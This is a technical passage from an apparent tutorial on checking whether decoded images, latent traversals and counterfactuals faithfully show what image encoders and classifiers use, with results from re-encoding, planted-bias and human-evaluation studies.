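A direction is usually shown as a strip of images. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) adds a smile vector to a face with weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 11 images per row. It also subtracts the vector, and it adds glasses to both a man and a woman. A direction that adds glasses to one face might only darken the eyes of another, so it is important to use several starting images. A grid with one starting image per row, like the one Sixt and colleagues used, makes such differences easy to spot. Choosing the starting images at random is safer than picking the clearest examples.

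The image at step 0 should be the decoder's reconstruction, not the original photograph. Otherwise viewers may attribute the decoder's errors to the direction. Reconstruction alone can also change the classifier's prediction. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, passing X-rays through the autoencoder lowered the predicted probability of disease by 0.12 on average when the disease was present and by 0.04 when it was absent. Printing the classifier's score on every image, as StylEx does, makes such changes visible.

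Small changes are easier to notice in motion. Cohen and colleagues turned their series into short looping videos, which radiologists who tried them found more intuitive than heat maps. A slider has the same advantage and lets the viewer stop at any point. But videos and sliders show one image at a time, which makes it hard to compare a direction's effect on ten faces, and they don't work on paper. A difference image can help in these cases. Cohen and colleagues made one by recording the largest change at each pixel across the series. It shows where something changed but not how, so it should accompany the strip, not replace it.

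### When a traversal goes wrong

Two attributes may change together, such as smile and gender. The cause may be a correlation in the labelled examples, a classifier that really uses both, or a decoder that has rarely seen one without the other. If $u$ is a clean direction for the unwanted attribute, we can remove it from $d$:

$$d'=d-\frac{d^{T}u}{u^{T}u}\,u$$

For a linear classifier, $w^{T}u$ also shows whether the unwanted attribute affects the score. If it does, removing the attribute makes tidier pictures but hides part of the explanation, so it is better to show $d'$ and $u$ in separate rows.

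Sometimes a step along a direction doesn't change the decoded images. If the classifier's score doesn't change either, the step is probably too small or the direction irrelevant. If the score changes a lot, the decoder may be unable to render the feature that the classifier uses, like the GAN that produced only healthy retinas. A better decoder might fix this, but a larger step won't.

Large steps can turn images into blur, stray artefacts or shapes that resemble nothing in the data. The classifier may still assign them to the new class with high confidence, as it did with the meaningless symbol it labelled 1. Such an image shows what the classifier will assign to the class, but not how it treats real photographs. Shorter steps help if the boundary lies within the region the data covers. If every path to the boundary produces broken images, the decoder can't show what would change the decision,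 and a nearby real image from the other class may be more informative.

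## Checking that the image shows what the encoder uses

A decoded image combines information about the input from the embedding with patterns the decoder learned from its training images. *Can VAEs Generate Novel Examples?* (Bozkurt, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case in which a VAE's decoder has unlimited capacity. Its best output for any vector would then be a weighted average of training images, with the largest weights on those whose embeddings lie nearest. At another extreme, the decoder ignores the vector. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) explains why the decoders in early VAEs for sequences generally did this unless researchers weakened them.

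The image can therefore be wrong in two ways. It can include details that the embedding has no information about, such as the two eyes that a decoder trained on faces will always draw. It can also leave out cues that affect the encoder's output, such as the signs of retinal disease that a generator trained without the classifier never drew.

In Hvilshøj and colleagues' test with random labels, a single white pixel marked the class. Their decoder, an exact inverse, drew that pixel. A decoder trained on squared error could drop it and still score well, because leaving it out adds only 1/784, or about 0.0013, to the mean squared error of a 28 × 28 image.

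### Re-encoding the decoded image

The re-encoding check passes the decoded image through the encoder again. With $z$ for the vector, $g$ for the decoder and $f$ for the encoder, it has four steps:

1. Decode $z$ and compute the squared distance $r=\lVert f(g(z))-z\rVert^2$.
2. Compute the squared distances between real images of the same class.
3. Compute each real image's squared distance to its nearest neighbour, which is a stricter standard.
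4. Compare the class probabilities at $z$ with those at $f(g(z))$.

The picture passes if $r$ is well below the usual distance within a class and the probabilities hardly change. Its embedding is then close to the original vector, so the decoder probably hasn't left out anything important. The picture can still contain invented details, because details that the encoder ignores don't change the embedding.

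The fourth step matters because distance alone can be misleading. In the earlier example, the prototypes are (1, 1) and (3, 2), and the query at (1.5, 2) has a 73% probability of class A. If the decoded image re-encodes to (1.7, 2.1), $r$ is only 0.05, but the probability drops to 50%. If it re-encodes to (2, 1), $r$ is 1.25, but the probability is still 73%.

If a picture fails this check, it should not be used to explain the vector. The decoder isn't always the cause, though, because some vectors are not the embedding of any image. For example, if every embedding has length 1 and a prototype has length 0.8, every image's embedding is at least 0.2 away from the prototype.

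### A decoder guided by the encoder

Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, built the re-encoding check into image generation. Their decoder needs no training. It steers Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator, towards an image with the desired embedding $z$.

At each step, the diffusion model has a noisy internal state $h_t$ and predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in it. Removing that noise gives a rough estimate $\hat x_t$ of the finished image. The method encodes this estimate, measures its distance from the target and adjusts the predicted noise:

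$$\epsilon'=\epsilon+w\,\nabla_{h_t}\lVert f(\hat x_t)-z\rVert^2$$

Because the model subtracts the noise, adding the gradient moves the image towards the target. Shirahama and colleagues first scale the gradient to the same length as $\epsilon$ and then set $w=4$. They repeat each of the first five steps up to 1,000 times because these steps largely determine the layout. They repeat each later step eight times. One image takes about two and a half hours on a single consumer graphics card.

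They tested the method on the embeddings of 200 photographs, half from COCO and half from ImageNet. The encoders were ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and a version of CLIP. The table gives the average squared distance from the target. The two columns have different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Image | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided decoder, closest image during the run | 0.08 | 8.6 |
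| Guided decoder, final image | 0.25 | 24.4 |
| Nearest real image in the dataset | 1.27 | 70.7 |
| RCDM, the trained diffusion decoder | not tested | 277.2 |

With CLIP, every generated image was closer to its target than the nearest real image was. With ResNet-50, this held for 195 of the 200 images. In the other five cases, the nearest real image belonged to the same class as the original, and ResNet-50's training moves the embeddings of such images closer together.

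For a third encoder, a large vision transformer, Shirahama and colleagues also measured distances within a class. The average squared distance between ten similar photographs of tuskers was 716, compared with 2,914 for 15 varied photographs. They judged their generated images to be remarkably close to the targets by this standard too.

RCDM's distance was about four times that of the nearest real image, so it fails the stricter standard. This supports the earlier suspicion that its samples only loosely follow the embeddings of label-trained encoders. However, the comparison favours the guided decoder, which minimises the distance reported in the table and keeps the closest image it finds. A small distance therefore shows that the guided decoder's search worked, but it is not independent evidence that the image accurately represents the embedding.

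### Close matches that look wrong

Three graduate students rated each generated image against the original photograph on a scale from 1 (no main object recognisable) to 4 (acceptably similar). With CLIP, the average rating was about 2.5. The students recognised the main objects in roughly 90% of images, but many images looked unrealistic. One image had an embedding very close to that of a grey fox photograph, but no fox was recognisable in it.

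The ResNet-50 results separate the two qualities more clearly. On COCO photographs, the guided decoder received a rating of 2.22 and RCDM 1.86. On ImageNet photographs, which RCDM had trained on, both received 2.40, even though the guided decoder's images matched their target embeddings much more closely.

The encoder gives the grey fox and the strange picture nearly the same embedding. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that such pictures reveal flaws in the encoder, such as an incomplete concept of a grey fox. But the search may also have found an unusual pattern that matches the embedding and has little to do with how the encoder handles ordinary photographs.

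Model metamers make this concern more serious. A metamer is an image optimised to produce the same activations in a network layer as a given photograph. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes how Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers for more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. Metamers from early layers were fairly easy to interpret, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people classified them little better than chance. All of these images would pass a re-encoding check at the layer they came from.

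Much of the strangeness seems to be specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that matching several networks at once can produce natural-looking ones. The search method also matters, because many images share nearly the same embedding and the method determines which of them the viewer sees. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different method to find images that a standard network treats alike, and other networks recognised these far more often than late-layer metamers.

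Real images can also be a poor standard of comparison when the target embedding lies far from all of theirs. CLIP places images and captions in one space, so Shirahama and colleagues tried decoding the embeddings of captions. The generated images had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to the captions, compared with 0.25 for the photographs they described, but looked completely different from those photographs. Scaling the captions' embeddings to the usual length of image embeddings made some objects barely recognisable. Decoding a photograph's embedding at 0.8 or 1.2 times its length still gave reasonable pictures, so the decoder was probably not at fault. Shirahama and colleagues conclude that no real images lie near the captions' embeddings. A prototype averaged from very different images could have the same problem, and measuring its distance to the nearest real embedding before decoding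 it would help detect this.

### VAEs that re-encode inconsistently

A VAE can fail the check on its own output. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit with an ordinary VAE, and the picture drifted away from the original. The encoder did not reliably map the decoder's images back to the vectors they came from.

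Even a perfect training loss would not prevent this, because the loss covers only a finite set of training images. It does not constrain the encoder's output for any other image, including those the decoder generates.

Some movement is normal even when the encoder is optimal. Cemgil and colleagues work out the linear case, where the decoder computes $Wz$ and assumes pixel noise with variance $v$. Decoding $z$ and re-encoding the result gives, on average,

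$$z'=(W^{T}W+vI)^{-1}W^{T}W\,z$$

With one latent dimension, $W^TW=1$ and $v=0.25$, this becomes $z'=0.8z$. Each round moves the vector a fifth of the way towards 0, so about a third of its length is left after five rounds. The effect disappears as $v$ approaches 0. For a VAE, it therefore helps to compare $r$ with the same measurement for the embeddings of real images, which shrink in the same way.

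To make the encoder and decoder consistent, Cemgil and colleagues added a term that decodes a vector, re-encodes the image and penalises the difference. The new encoder was also much more robust to small, deliberate changes to the image. They trained a linear classifier to recognise digits from the embeddings, then let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy under attack was 5.8% with the ordinary VAE and 88.1% with the consistent one. The ordinary VAE's result suggests another reason for failed checks, which is that a little blur from the decoder might move an image's embedding as far as these pixel changes did.

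The consistent VAE generated somewhat worse images, with an FID of 15.46 compared with 12.44. In another version, they froze the decoder of a trained VAE and retrained only the encoder on generated images, which left the FID at 12.44 and raised accuracy under attack to 72.8%. Either version suits a project that can still change its encoder. Someone inspecting an encoder already in use can't apply either, because both would produce a different encoder. That person could instead train the decoder so that its images re-encode well, but $r$ would then be part of the training objective and, as with the guided decoder, a weaker test.

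### Decoding the same vector several times

Decoding the same vector repeatedly helps to find invented details that re-encoding misses. This involves generating at least ten images with different starting noise, listing their visible properties, and counting how many images have each one. As with RCDM, a property that varies probably comes from the decoder. In Shirahama and colleagues' pictures of one dog, for example, all three runs put an object around the neck, but it was red in only one. The object may come from the embedding, but it is doubtful that its colour does.

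Constancy alone does not show that a property comes from the vector, since a face decoder draws two eyes every time. The check also requires decoding vectors from other images. If the property appears just as often there, it may only reflect what the decoder usually draws. Small samples are also weak evidence of constancy. Even if ten out of ten images show a property, its true frequency could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level.

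The distances don't replace this comparison. When Shirahama and colleagues ran their decoder a second time on all 200 photographs with CLIP, the average distances were similar to those of the first run. They take this as a sign of stability, but two quite different pictures can be equally close to the target.

An autoencoder or VAE decoder produces the same picture each time from a given embedding, so one can instead train several decoders with different random seeds on the same frozen encoder. Details that differ between their pictures are unreliable. However, the decoders all learn from the same images, so they may all add the same false details.

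### Shuffled embeddings and untrained encoders

Researchers who reconstruct images from brain activity have a similar problem. Their systems convert a brain recording into a vector and pass it to a powerful image generator. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) finds that such methods produce realistic pictures but generalise poorly. Modern generators have made it unsafe to treat realism as a sign of accuracy, as people did when realism was hard to achieve.

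Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the point as a ratio:

$$B=\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{faithful})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{not faithful})}$$

A convincing picture is evidence only to the extent that $B$ exceeds 1. Suppose a faithful picture looks convincing 90% of the time and an unfaithful one does 2% of the time. Then $B$ is 0.90/0.02 = 45. If the researchers make 20 independent attempts and show only the best, the chance that at least one unfaithful picture looks convincing rises to 33%, and $B$ falls to about 3. Sharpening a picture can't restore the lost evidence, because processing that uses only the embedding cannot add information about the original image.

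*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, reports that researchers have produced convincing images even from randomised brain data by repeatedly generating images and selecting the best.

For an image encoder, the corresponding test is to shuffle the embeddings:

1. Decode the embeddings of a set of real images and score how well each picture matches its original.
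2. Pair each original with a picture decoded from another class, and score the pairs again.
3. Do the same with pictures decoded from other images of the same class.

If the true pairs score clearly higher than both kinds of shuffled pair, the pictures contain information about individual images. If they score higher only than the pairs from different classes, the pictures show the class and little else. VPE's clean traffic signs would give this result by design, because the decoder is trained to produce the same target for every photograph of a class. If all three scores are equal, the pictures come from what the decoder learned in training rather than from the embedding.

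The gap between the similarity scores for matched and shuffled pairs matters more than the matched score itself. If matched pairs score 0.80 and shuffled pairs from the same class score 0.75, the individual embedding accounts for only 0.05 of the similarity. Zhang and colleagues propose a normalised measure of this kind for brain decoding, with a comparison within each category, but they have not yet validated it on independent data. Any selection of the best pictures must also be applied in the shuffled runs, or the comparison is unfair.

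Comparison with an untrained encoder tests whether a picture depends on what the encoder learned. Researchers give a network of the same design random weights, train a new decoder on its embeddings and produce the same kinds of pictures. An untrained network can preserve much of an image because random filters mix the pixels without necessarily deleting them. If its pictures are as detailed as the trained encoder's, the detail is real but isn't evidence of an effect of training.

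The test is especially useful for directions computed from class means. Photographs of people smiling differ from photographs of people not smiling, so even an untrained encoder might yield a convincing smile direction. In that case, it would be wrong to present the direction as something the encoder had learned.

### Making the change in real images

Decoded images can suggest what the encoder uses, and real images can then test the suggestion:

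1. Write down the suspected cue and the expected effect before looking at any results.
2. Change the cue in a few dozen real images, by taking new photographs or by editing.
3. Make a second change of similar size that should have no effect.
4. Record how much each change moves the classifier's log-odds.

Suppose a decoded traversal that whitens the stove raises a classifier's log-odds of "frying pan" by 2. To test whether the stove is responsible, one could photograph the same pans on a white stove and on a wooden table. If the log-odds are 1.8 higher for the photographs on the white stove, and an irrelevant change has almost no effect, the stove explains most of the increase. If they are only 0.3 higher, something else in the decoded images must account for most of it, perhaps something too faint to see.

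The check can also separate cues that occur together. Hvilshøj and colleagues concluded from decoded faces that their lipstick classifier responded to makeup in general. Running the classifier on photographs of the same people wearing only lipstick, and then only eye makeup, would test this directly.

A failed check doesn't always refute the suggestion. Editing can leave seams or unnatural lighting that affect the encoder, so the second change should be made with the same software. Some changes, such as making a heart larger in an X-ray, are hard to make without a generator. Passing the check shows that the cue affects the output, but not that it is the only or strongest cue.

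### Planting a known bias

In ordinary data, nobody knows for certain which cues an encoder uses, so there is no answer to compare the pictures with. Planting a cue provides one. Sixt and colleagues did this in their images of abstract animals, and the same steps work elsewhere:

1. Add a cue, such as a small mark, to the training images so that it nearly always agrees with the label.
2. Train the encoder, and confirm on images where cue and label disagree that it relies on the cue.
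3. Produce the decoded images and have someone who doesn't know the cue describe what changes.
4. Repeat with an encoder trained on images where the cue is unrelated to the label.

The decoder passes if its pictures show the cue for the biased encoder but not for the other encoder. If the cue doesn't appear for the biased encoder, the decoder could also fail to show a similar cue in real data. If it appears for both, the decoder draws the cue whether or not the encoder relies on it.

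*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) compared four diffusion-based methods for making counterfactual images in this way. In one dataset, the label depended on the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness usually agreed with it. In another, celebrity photographs were labelled as smiling or not smiling, and a copyright tag in the corner was usually more visible for one of the labels. A third used tissue images in which the hospital's technical traces were correlated with cancer.

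They used a second network, trained on data without the false correlation, to check whether each counterfactual had changed the true class. If it had changed only the misleading cue, they added the image to the training data with its original label and retrained the classifier. A method that exposes the cue should therefore raise accuracy, so they used accuracy as an indirect measure of success. The table gives average accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of label and cue. A classifier that uses only the cue would score 50%.

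| Dataset | Before correction | SCE | ACE | DiME | FastDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 94.5% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% |
| Copyright tag | 51.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% |
| Tissue | 55.3% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% |

ACE did almost as well as SCE with the copyright tag but gave no improvement with the background. Bender and colleagues say that some of these methods favour features that cover few pixels, which would explain the difference. A decoder that passes with one planted cue can therefore fail with another, so the planted cue should resemble the suspected one in size, contrast and position.

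SCE is the researchers' own method. A network judged the images in this comparison, so the scores don't show what people would notice. The published examples are consistent with the scores: SCE's images changed the background or the tag before correction, and the small square or the facial expression afterwards.

### Explanations without a generator

Some researchers avoid the problem by not using a generator. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. If a GAN turns a healthy scan into a diseased one, the changes may reflect the classifier, the GAN's learned priors or flaws in the search, and the viewer can't tell which.

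Their method takes its material from real images. It first collects images that the classifier labels as diseased and covers parts of each to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that label. A stricter version also requires that covering those pixels changes the label. To explain why a new image was labelled healthy, it then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the most similar diseased image and look up its set of decisive pixels.
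2. Place a small rectangle on the new image, by default at the centre of the decisive region in the diseased one.
3. Move the pixel values inside the rectangle step by step towards the values of the decisive pixels.
4. Stop when the classifier changes its answer. If it doesn't, try a larger rectangle.

The last step smooths the edges of the changed area. The method needs no training beyond the classifier's and gives the same result every time. A doctor can also choose the location, which makes the method a form of the real-image check.

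Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled healthy. They counted a success only if the label changed and the new image stayed within a set distance of the original. With tight distance limits, the stricter version did best, succeeding on 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images. With looser limits on the skin images, a GAN and a diffusion model succeeded more often, but they altered the images substantially. The GAN's outputs were also much more alike than the original images, which suggests that it had learned to make one standard change to every image.

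These results support the concern about generators, but the success measure favours the new method, which searches for the smallest change that works. The method copies brightness and colour values but not the shape or texture of a tumour, so even a small change may create a bright patch that no disease would produce. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, and a classifier that a patch can fool has a weakness. But the patch doesn't show that the classifier relies on brightness to classify ordinary scans. Covering pixels with a fixed value also creates unnatural images, which could affect the choice of decisive pixels.

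As a baseline, Kelly and colleagues pasted the whole decisive region from the diseased image into the healthy one, which preserves its texture. This changed the label on many skin images, but it often replaced the entire lesion, so the viewer learned little about which part mattered. Both approaches also depend on having suitable diseased images to borrow from. Nobody has yet tested whether doctors find the new counterfactuals useful, and the researchers leave this to future work.

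Borrowing pixels from real images is a good alternative to a decoder for finding what would change one image's label. It can't show a prototype or a direction in the embedding space, because neither has pixels to borrow. Showing those still requires a decoder, and editing a real image can then test what the decoder's pictures suggest.

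## Testing whether people understand the model better

A decoded image can accurately show what the encoder uses and still mislead viewers, who may overlook the decisive change or give too much weight to a trivial one. Only tests with people can reveal this, and most of the decoders described so far have never been tested this way. Two detailed studies suggest that some latent spaces are much easier for people to learn than others, and that decoded images don't always help more than a plain grid of examples.

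### What to measure

Felt understanding is the easiest thing to measure, for example by asking people to rate how much sense the pictures make, but such ratings are unreliable. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers examples of what single latent coordinates do and asked whether each one made sense. On simple shapes, the average ratings were nearly the same for a plain autoencoder, whose coordinates mix several properties (3.9 out of 5), and a model whose coordinates each control exactly one (3.8). Questions about trust have a similar weakness. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

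Another option is to show people new images and ask them to predict the model's output. This is objective, but people can often score well without understanding the model. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a participant who ignores the explanation and names the object will predict about 95% of its answers. If there are two classes and the classifier gets half of the test images wrong, the same participant scores 50%. The task can also be too hard to separate good explanations from bad ones. Sixt and colleagues point to low accuracy in an earlier study of this kind.

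A researcher can also plant a bias, as in the earlier checks of decoders, and ask people to find it. The task resembles a real use of decoders, which is to find out that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't.

Finally, researchers can ask people to adjust a latent vector with sliders until the decoder draws a target image. This tests whether people know what each coordinate does, but not whether they understand the classifier, because someone can learn which slider rotates a digit without knowing whether rotation affects the digit's classification.

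### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross and colleagues developed the steering task. The participant sees a starting image $g(z)$ and a target image $g(z')$, both drawn by the decoder $g$, and one slider for each coordinate of $z$. Moving a slider immediately updates the starting image and a percentage showing how well it matches the target. The participant solves the question when the match reaches 90%, or 75% for handwritten digits. After 30 seconds of active effort, or 45 seconds for digits, the participant may skip the question.

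For digits, the match is the number of pixels that are white in both images divided by the number that are white in at least one. If each digit has 100 white pixels and they share 86, the match is 86/114, or about 75%. The decoder also generates the target, so some setting of the sliders always reproduces it exactly.

They used three datasets. The first, dSprites, contains white shapes on a black background that differ in shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The second, Sinelines, contains line charts made by adding a straight line and a wave,

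$$x_t=z_1t+z_2+z_3\sin(z_4t+z_5)$$

so its five properties are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. The third was MNIST.

For dSprites and Sinelines, the researchers compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose five sliders control the five true properties. MNIST has no known list of true properties, so they compared the autoencoder and VAE with three models designed to have more readable coordinates. InfoGAN is a GAN trained to give some of its inputs a recognisable effect. The β-TCVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between coordinates. The semi-supervised β-TCVAE also receives the digit's label during training, and participants chose the digit with ten buttons.

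The researchers recruited crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Ninety took part in the experiments on dSprites and Sinelines. Of these, 30 used the sliders, 15 for each dataset, and the other 60 answered questions about static pictures. Each of the 30 worked with all three models and attempted five questions per model. Another 105 worked with MNIST, 15 for each of seven models, and attempted seven questions each. The researchers also watched students think aloud as they worked, 3 with the artificial datasets and 10 with MNIST.

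The table shows the results for models with five latent dimensions. The completion rate is the average share of questions that people solved, and difficulty is their rating from 1 to 7. Reconstruction errors are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Model | Reconstruction error | Completion rate | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 6.5 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 8.1 | 51% | 6.2 |
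| dSprites | True properties | 8.9 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.6 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 3.3 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True properties | 0.0 | 83% | 4.0 |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 15.5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| MNIST | VAE | 16.2 | 40% | 5.9 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | not reported | 51% | 5.7 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 25.4 | 62% | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 20.8 | 73% | 3.4 |

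On dSprites and MNIST, the autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error, but people did worst at controlling it. On Sinelines, the model with the true properties had no reconstruction error, because it used the formula that generated the data, and people did best with it. A space can therefore be readable and reconstruct well, but low reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to whether people can read the space.

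The VAE's advantage over the autoencoder depended on the data. The VAE more than tripled the completion rate on dSprites but hardly changed it on MNIST, where people rated it slightly harder than the autoencoder. This weakens the common expectation that replacing an autoencoder with a VAE will make its coordinates readable. AutoProtoNet proposes this replacement to get more detailed images, but the MNIST result gives little reason to expect more readable coordinates too.

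Increasing the number of dimensions from five to ten improved the autoencoder's reconstructions but didn't help participants. Its reconstruction error on MNIST fell from 15.5 to 7.2, while the completion rate went from 38% to 35%. The median participant solved one of seven questions with ten dimensions, compared with three with five. The semi-supervised model's completion rate hardly changed, going from 73% to 71%.

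### How certain the differences are

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so after correction a result needed a p-value below about 0.00011 to count as significant. The difference in completion rate between the autoencoder and the true properties met this threshold on both artificial datasets. On MNIST, the difference in completion rate between the autoencoder and the semi-supervised model did not ($p=0.0006$), but the difference in pixel error, summed over the whole time a person worked on a question, did. The smaller differences, including the VAE's advantage over the autoencoder on dSprites, are less certain, and each rate comes from only 15 people.

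Exclusions probably made the hardest models look better than they were. For MNIST, the researchers kept only people who solved at least one question, and needed 156 participants to end up with 105. They kept 88% of those who used the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model but only 42% of those who used the ten-dimensional autoencoder. If everyone they excluded solved nothing, including them would lower the completion rates to about 62% and 15%. However, several people who used the models with buttons for choosing a category failed because they never noticed that they could use the buttons.

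The students' comments support the main result. None of the ten who worked with MNIST said they could make sense of the autoencoder's sliders, and nine found the semi-supervised model the easiest to understand. They could also write a label next to each slider, and students independently gave some of the semi-supervised model's sliders similar names, such as "rotation". On average, only 20% of the students could label a given autoencoder slider.

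When the sliders made sense, students chose the right one and knew roughly how far to move it. Otherwise, they moved one slider after another and watched the percentage. One student said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. People can therefore sometimes solve a question without learning anything about the space, so it is useful to measure speed, slider movements and labels as well as the completion rate.

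### Why static traversals gave no clear answer

For each question, the other 60 crowd workers saw a static image and had to decide whether one of its coordinates was low, medium or high. To help them, one group saw traversals, in five rows of seven images, and the other saw eight example images for each level. Both groups could ask for more examples. Guessing would score 33%.

| Pictures | Autoencoder | VAE | True properties |
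|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, grouped examples | 61% | 76% | 75% |
| dSprites, traversals | 56% | 73% | 60% |
| Sinelines, grouped examples | 81% | 67% | 65% |

No difference between the models passed the corrected significance threshold. With grouped examples from Sinelines, people even scored highest on the autoencoder. This may be because the students, according to their comments, matched the test image to the most similar-looking example without trying to work out what the coordinate meant. The autoencoder's examples at each level sometimes looked so alike that matching was easy.

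The true properties had the opposite problem. Rotation is easy to understand, but a rotation close to 0 looks almost the same as one close to a full turn, so people could barely tell "low" from "high". A wave's frequency is also hard to see when its amplitude is small. Accuracy was close to 100% for some properties, such as shape and slope, and close to guessing for others, such as rotation and phase.

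The layout of a strip affected the answers. People had trouble with horizontal position when the images also ran from left to right, but they answered questions about vertical position almost perfectly. A vertical strip or an animation may therefore work better for a direction that moves an object sideways.

The two groups had different tasks as well as different pictures, and only the slider users received continuous feedback, so the results don't show that sliders teach people more than traversals do. Ross and colleagues deliberately designed the static task without the features they considered important for learning. A fairer comparison would let some people study traversals and others explore with sliders, then ask both groups the same questions.

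### Better understanding or an easier search?

People might solve more questions with a model because its sliders make the target easier to find by chance. The autoencoder's low reconstruction error on MNIST suggests that it can draw a wider variety of images, which gives people more wrong images to search through. The β-TCVAE has the highest error and probably the narrowest range of images, so random slider movements should reach the target sooner.

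Ross and colleagues argue that this may explain part of the difference but can't explain all of it. On MNIST, people did better with the semi-supervised model than with the β-TCVAE, even though the semi-supervised model had lower error and therefore probably a wider range. On Sinelines, they did best with the model with no error. Performance also improved most consistently from earlier to later questions for the true properties and the semi-supervised model, which suggests that people were learning.

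The Sinelines result is strong because the true-property model can draw every chart in the dataset. The MNIST result is weaker because the semi-supervised model lets people choose the correct digit with one click, so its advantage over the β-TCVAE may come mostly from the ten buttons rather than from more readable sliders. That model shows what labels can contribute, but not that training without labels would do as well.

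Another possible cause is that each slider covers its coordinate's full range in the data, independently of the others. If two coordinates always rise together in real embeddings, many slider combinations lie far from the data and may decode to nonsense. This is more likely in a plain autoencoder, which has no KL penalty to encourage embeddings to fill the space. Such combinations would make the search harder even for someone who understood each coordinate.

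A computer program could separate these causes by starting from the same images and moving one slider at a time, keeping any change that improved the match. If the program also solved 15% of the questions with the autoencoder and 75% with the true properties, ease of search would be enough to explain people's results. If it did equally well with both, understanding would be the more likely explanation.

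The task also needs adapting for a few-shot encoder. Ross and colleagues warn that sliders for tens or hundreds of dimensions could overwhelm people, and AutoProtoNet's embeddings have 1,600 dimensions. But a 5-way decision depends on at most four directions, so four sliders would cover everything that affects it. The starting image and target could differ only along these four directions. To connect the task to the classifier's decisions, the screen could show the class probabilities as people move an image from one class to another.

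### Two abstract animals and a planted bias

Sixt and colleagues tested more directly whether pictures help people understand a classifier. They wrote an image generator, Two4Two, that draws two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each with four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. Peeky has one pair of legs pulled in towards the middle of its body, while Stretchy's are pushed outwards. Participants could learn the difference in minutes, and nobody had prior beliefs about which colours the animals should have.

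The legs' position is a number from 0 to 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so between 0.48 and 0.52 the legs don't reveal the class. This gives the classifier a reason to use other cues. The researchers planted two:

- Animal colour provides extra information when the legs are ambiguous. In this range, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Away from it, the colour gradually becomes random.
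- Block shape agrees with the class when the legs already make it clear. Obvious Peekies mostly have cubes, and obvious Stretchies mostly have rounded blocks. In ambiguous cases, the shape is random and gives no extra information.

Background colour and body posture had no connection with the class. The classifier, the invertible network described earlier, reached 96.7% accuracy.

The network may not have learned to use a planted cue, so the researchers tested this separately. They changed one attribute of an image, kept everything else the same and recorded the change in the classifier's score. Changing the legs' position reversed 41.7% of predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for block shape. They also calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in the score changes that a straight-line relation with the attribute explains. Changing an attribute with a high $R^2$ shifts the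 score in a consistent direction.

### Counterfactual images against a simple grid

The main study compared three kinds of explanation, each with the same number of images. One group saw counterfactual images made by moving embeddings along the classifier's weights, with one starting image per row. Another saw a grid of 50 images from the dataset, arranged in five columns ranging from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The third saw images illustrating concepts, which were patterns found automatically inside the network, with the regions matching each concept highlighted.

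After watching training videos, participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier and explained why. Guessing would score 50%. A preliminary study with 50 people had confirmed that the grid left room for improvement, since 86% recognised the legs' position as relevant but only 49% recognised colour.

The researchers recruited 240 people for the main study through the research platform Prolific, 80 for each explanation. They excluded those whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, leaving 192 for analysis. The table shows the share of correct answers and how the classifier responded to each attribute.

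| Attribute | Predictions reversed | $R^2$ | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | about 3.5% | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

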